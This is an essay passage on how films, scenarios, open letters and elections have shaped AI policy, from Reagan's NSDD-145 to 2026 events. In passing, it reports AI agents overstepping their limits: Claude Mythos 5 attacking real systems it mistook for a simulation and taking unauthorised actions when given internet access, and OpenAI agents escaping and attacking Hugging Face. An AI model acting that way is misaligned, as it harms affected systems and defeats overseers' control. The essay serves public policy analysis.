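The boldest part of the policy did not last either. NSDD-145 made the NSA's director responsible for the security of government computers that held sensitive information, even if it was not secret. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to a spy agency having so much power at home. In 1987 he led Congress in passing a law that returned responsibility for civilian systems to a civilian standards agency and limited the NSA to technical help. Kaplan writes that the issue then disappeared from high-level politics until the 1990s.

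*WarGames* is also about an uncontrollable machine. Its computer cannot tell a game from a war and keeps trying to launch real missiles. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it attacked real systems that it took for a simulation. But officials took from the film the danger they already knew about. NSDD-145 covers spies, criminals and terrorists getting into computers and does not address computers that act dangerously by themselves.

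### What Biden saw at Camp David

Forty years later, President Joe Biden also watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David. He and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*).

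Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried about AI before he saw the film, although news outlets later ran headlines about a film that led to an executive order. Biden had discussed AI with campaigners in San Francisco in June 2023, a month before the film opened. He also raised it with his Cabinet and his science advisers, and Reed described him as "impressed and alarmed" by fake images of himself and by software that could clone a voice from three seconds of sound.

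The order Biden signed on 30 October required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. It also told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, which Boak and O'Brien trace to his concern about fake images and voices. Labour and civil rights groups had pressed for protection against harms that AI was already causing. Nobody involved has tied any clause to the film. Reed said only that Biden was already worried and became more so, whereas Reagan's question started a chain of memos.

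The order changed what the government and companies had to do. By late January 2024, agencies had completed the actions due in the first 90 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

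Military officials use fiction too, mostly to explain what they already think. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) describes how two Pentagon leaders used *The Terminator*. General Paul Selva spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", asking how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how America should respond if its rivals built Terminators that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Selva's question suggests caution and Work's suggests competition, so the film can hardly have determined either man's policy. Reynolds worries that such talk distracts officials from more immediate uses of AI, such as sorting the data that armies use to choose targets.

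### "AI 2027" and its readers

In April 2025, a small research group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed account of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. In it, companies automate their own research and lose track of their systems' goals. It has two endings, one in which the companies slow down and one in which they race on. The group presented it as a forecast, not a recommendation, and later added a note that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

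The best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in government is Vice-President JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government might have to pause AI development, and Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Some readers of *AI 2027* saw this answer as a failure, while others were impressed that he had not dismissed the idea. If the scenario changed Vance's views, the change did not show in policy. Two months after the interview, the administration published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

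In June 2025, a month before that plan came out, members of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party discussed losing control of AI more openly than Congress usually had. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army", according to a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that he was also working on an "AGI Safety Act" to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Another member, Jill Tokuda, told Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. The Republican chairman instead called AI "the space race of the 21st century", according to the transcript from the House Select Committee (2025).

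The hearing took place 12 weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, but the timing alone does not show that one influenced the other. The film clip Krishnamoorthi played is also weak evidence that fiction influences politicians, since a politician who shows a clip has usually already decided what to say.

The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. He made two requests in his opening remarks on 30 September 2026, which he published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He wanted much more openness from AI companies, and complained that outside evaluators had spent only six days at OpenAI investigating one of several escapes by its AI agents. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death and being forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs. He also wanted the leading companies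 to spend far less of their computing power on automating AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half.

Kokotajlo introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned after losing confidence in the company, and did not mention *AI 2027*. His old job may have helped him get the invitation as much as his scenario did. Congress has enacted neither request. His group has also moved from prediction to advice. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) contains the plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

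### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. These signatures made it harder to dismiss the warning as uninformed about the technology, but some critics suspected that the companies wanted to shape the rules or advertise the power of their products.

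Its influence is easiest to trace in Europe, where two leaders quoted it.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The extinction statement appears |
| 7 June | Britain announces an international summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Britain names the investor Ian Hogarth as head of its taskforce |
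| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quotes the statement to the European Parliament |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes it in a speech on AI |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

Britain announced the summit eight days after the statement, but the statement cannot have given Sunak the idea of acting on AI. Before it was published, Britain had funded the taskforce and Sunak had discussed existential risk with the company heads. The statement did give him a respectable sentence to quote, and perhaps some confidence that he would not look foolish.

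Hogarth's appointment is better evidence that expert warnings in general mattered. He published his warning about advanced AI in the *Financial Times* in April, and by June he was running the government's response. His taskforce, which the government funded and staffed with people who took the danger seriously, became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Its staff test the most advanced models, and they were the British testers who gave Mythos 5 internet access and saw it take unauthorised actions.

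At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. It imposed no obligations. The companies' promise to let governments test their models was also voluntary, so Britain gained the ability to examine dangerous systems before it had any power to stop them.

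The European Union did pass a binding law, its AI Act, but the Commission had proposed it in 2021, and negotiators were close to finishing it by the time von der Leyen quoted the statement. Boak and O'Brien do not mention the statement in their account of how Biden's order came about. Someone in the White House had probably read it, but the people they interviewed credited other things.

### A prohibition with two conditions

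The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.

Its signatories agree on little else. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, counted more than 1,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice both signed. Hardin also lists Mike Mullen, who, like General Vessey, once chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the 2023 sentence. That sentence called preventing extinction a priority but did not require companies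 to stop building, as a prohibition would.

The prohibition would stay in place until both conditions were met, so the public could still refuse a design that scientists agreed was safe. This resembles the arrangement in which experts judge the size of a risk and the public decides whether to accept it. Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about scientific agreement fairly well but leaves out the one about public support.

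Critics thought the statement too vague to be useful. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House until that summer, argued that no government could turn it into policy. The statement does not specify how many scientists must agree to make a consensus or what counts as buy-in. Informed people in the field still disagree widely after weeks of argument, so scientists might never reach a consensus, and a prohibition meant to be temporary could then become permanent, as Bostrom fears. Supporters can answer that a statement of principle does not need the detail of a law, and that disagreement among scientists about whether a machine will kill everyone is a good reason not to build it.

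Nolan names Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies the statement asked to halt, and none of them did. Eleven months later, several of their leaders called for a slower pace, but the reasons they gave were AI's recent progress and its growing role in research. Nobody has shown that the statement persuaded them. In Congress, the idea has gone no further than a proposed law to ban superintelligence, the one Data for Progress polled voters about.

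### What officials themselves believe

Warnings have changed few rules, but a 2026 survey suggests that disbelief among officials is not the reason. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% served or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, notes that nearly half had worked for the Defense Department.

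The median respondent put the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports the median as a share of respondents, stating that 33% of them expected to lose control.

Far fewer expected mass death. Only 40% gave at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, defined as at least 10 million deaths, so the median was below 5%. The specialists' median estimate for losing control within ten years was more than six times as high, even though the catastrophe question covered a much longer period. Some may have pictured a gradual loss of control instead of a machine that fights people. When they ranked threats to national security, 39% put humans slowly ceding decisions to AI in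 their top three, while 72% chose misuse by America's adversaries. Most of the public also worries more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone.

The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe respondents would accept to keep America's lead in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in one place that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, but the 61% includes people who think the risk equals their limit.

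The respondents were probably not typical officials. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, funded the survey, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey had 70 questions, so officials with no interest in the subject were unlikely to answer it. Many respondents had also left government and could no longer change the rules. Still, the results suggest that fear of losing control extends beyond filmgoers and AI safety researchers.

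They also help explain why belief does not become policy. In a separate set of questions, 93% of 42 cybersecurity specialists favoured mandatory rules on AI's cybersecurity risks. The institute remarks that such agreement, expressed anonymously, has not led to broad public calls for regulation. In written answers, respondents complained that senior officials lacked technical knowledge and depended on the industry to tell them what AI could do. Officials in that position may be frightened of AI but not know what rules to propose.

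The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. By 3 August, leading Democrats and Republicans on a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Decades of films and three years of open letters had rarely prompted such a quick response, although these officials were asking for information and were not yet making rules.

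### AI in the 2026 midterms

The public influences policy most directly through elections. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes AI as newly prominent in the campaign. Candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. Superintelligence was not among the main subjects.

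AI does not seem to have decided many votes. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than one in 200 said AI or data centres mattered most to their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Yet in a Quinnipiac poll a few weeks earlier, most Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Both results can be true, because a poll that asks only for a voter's most important issue does not record their other concerns.

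Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest how both could be partly right. AI touched on issues that mattered to voters, such as the economy, corruption and a feeling that the government serves the rich. A voter who feared losing a job to a chatbot might well have named the economy when polled. But even if some of those votes were really about AI, it would be hard to attribute a landslide of this size to it.

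Politicians may respond to the issue anyway, because they have also been watching campaign spending. A campaign fund called Leading the Future began with more than $100 million, much of it from technology investors and a founder of OpenAI, to discourage regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October the fund had reported no new donations for a quarter, and groups that favoured AI safety had become a major source of funds. After the election, Hashim judged that the safety groups had done well and the industry's had done badly. That does not prove that the safety groups' advertisements won seats, since campaign groups like to back candidates who are going to win. But members of Congress who believe that opposing AI safety is politically dangerous may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

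Voters changed some rules directly by passing more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. According to Hashim, the bank Goldman Sachs warned that short-term halts to construction might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Training advanced AI takes enormous computing power, so these votes may delay superintelligence more than any statement about extinction has, or they might just move the buildings to another state or country. The voters were deciding about their electricity bills, not whether a superintelligence would be safe, and most would presumably accept a data centre that lowered those bills.

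### An accord without a slowdown

Trump has rejected what most Americans tell pollsters they want. When company leaders called for a slower pace in September, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. He had some reason to think this would do him little political harm, because so few people considered AI their main issue. But in the AP-NORC poll that Fortune reported in October, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

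Two weeks after that outburst, on 29 September, he and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean any AI, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The accord therefore covers the industry's present and future products, and its title does not mean that the government has a policy on machines far more capable than people.

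Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports his appointment. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI's risks, including loss of control of models, and asked for a system for reporting incidents.

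These steps bring policy closer to public opinion on oversight, since about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Policy has not moved closer to public opinion on the pace of development. Three-quarters of Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop, but a company could hire all the auditors the accord requires without delaying any of its models.

Nobody has shown what led Trump to sign. Polls, incidents and the leaders' appeals all came beforehand. But the auditors resemble the outside evaluators that Dario Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to accept. This resemblance is better evidence than timing alone, and it suggests that the companies influenced the accord more than the public did. It was also easy for the companies to agree to something they had offered.

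The administration chose a voluntary agreement even though it had the power to do more. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), a Lawfare analysis, argues that the government is in practice licensing AI models. The president opposes slowing the industry, but he has shown that he can stop a particular product within days.

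### Attention, rules and how long they last

Stories and experts' open letters have mostly drawn attention rather than led to rules. Where a story did lead to a rule, as in 1984, specialists had already half prepared the policy and needed a president to care. Latham and the NSA had done much of that work before Reagan watched the film. A film or scenario about superintelligence would have less to build on, because no comparable group of officials has a worked-out ban, though MIRI and the AI Futures Project have each drafted one outside government.

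Experts have had more effect by taking government jobs than by signing statements. Britain's testing institute has continued to operate since the prime minister who founded it left office, while the next president cancelled Biden's order, which contained stronger requirements. Orders and directives can be signed and cancelled quickly. But the institute may have lasted partly because companies had little reason to oppose it, since it could not force them to do anything.

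Public opinion has produced the clearest binding rules, but these are the data-centre measures, which deal with a subject close to people's homes. On superintelligence itself, it has so far produced only proposals. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of a powerful House committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue, much like the off switch that most voters want. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes plans in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. It also reports that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, treats self-improving AI as a new kind of catastrophic risk.

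WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda when it meets in January 2027, with hearings and subpoenas. Hearings are likely because committees can hold them without the president's approval. A law that made the accord's audits compulsory, or slowed development, would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. The Democrats' majorities are large but well short of two-thirds, so an override would need many Republican votes. Republican members who voted for it would have some support from their voters, 54% of whom think AI is developing too fast, but hardly any voters of either party yet choose a candidate on that issue.
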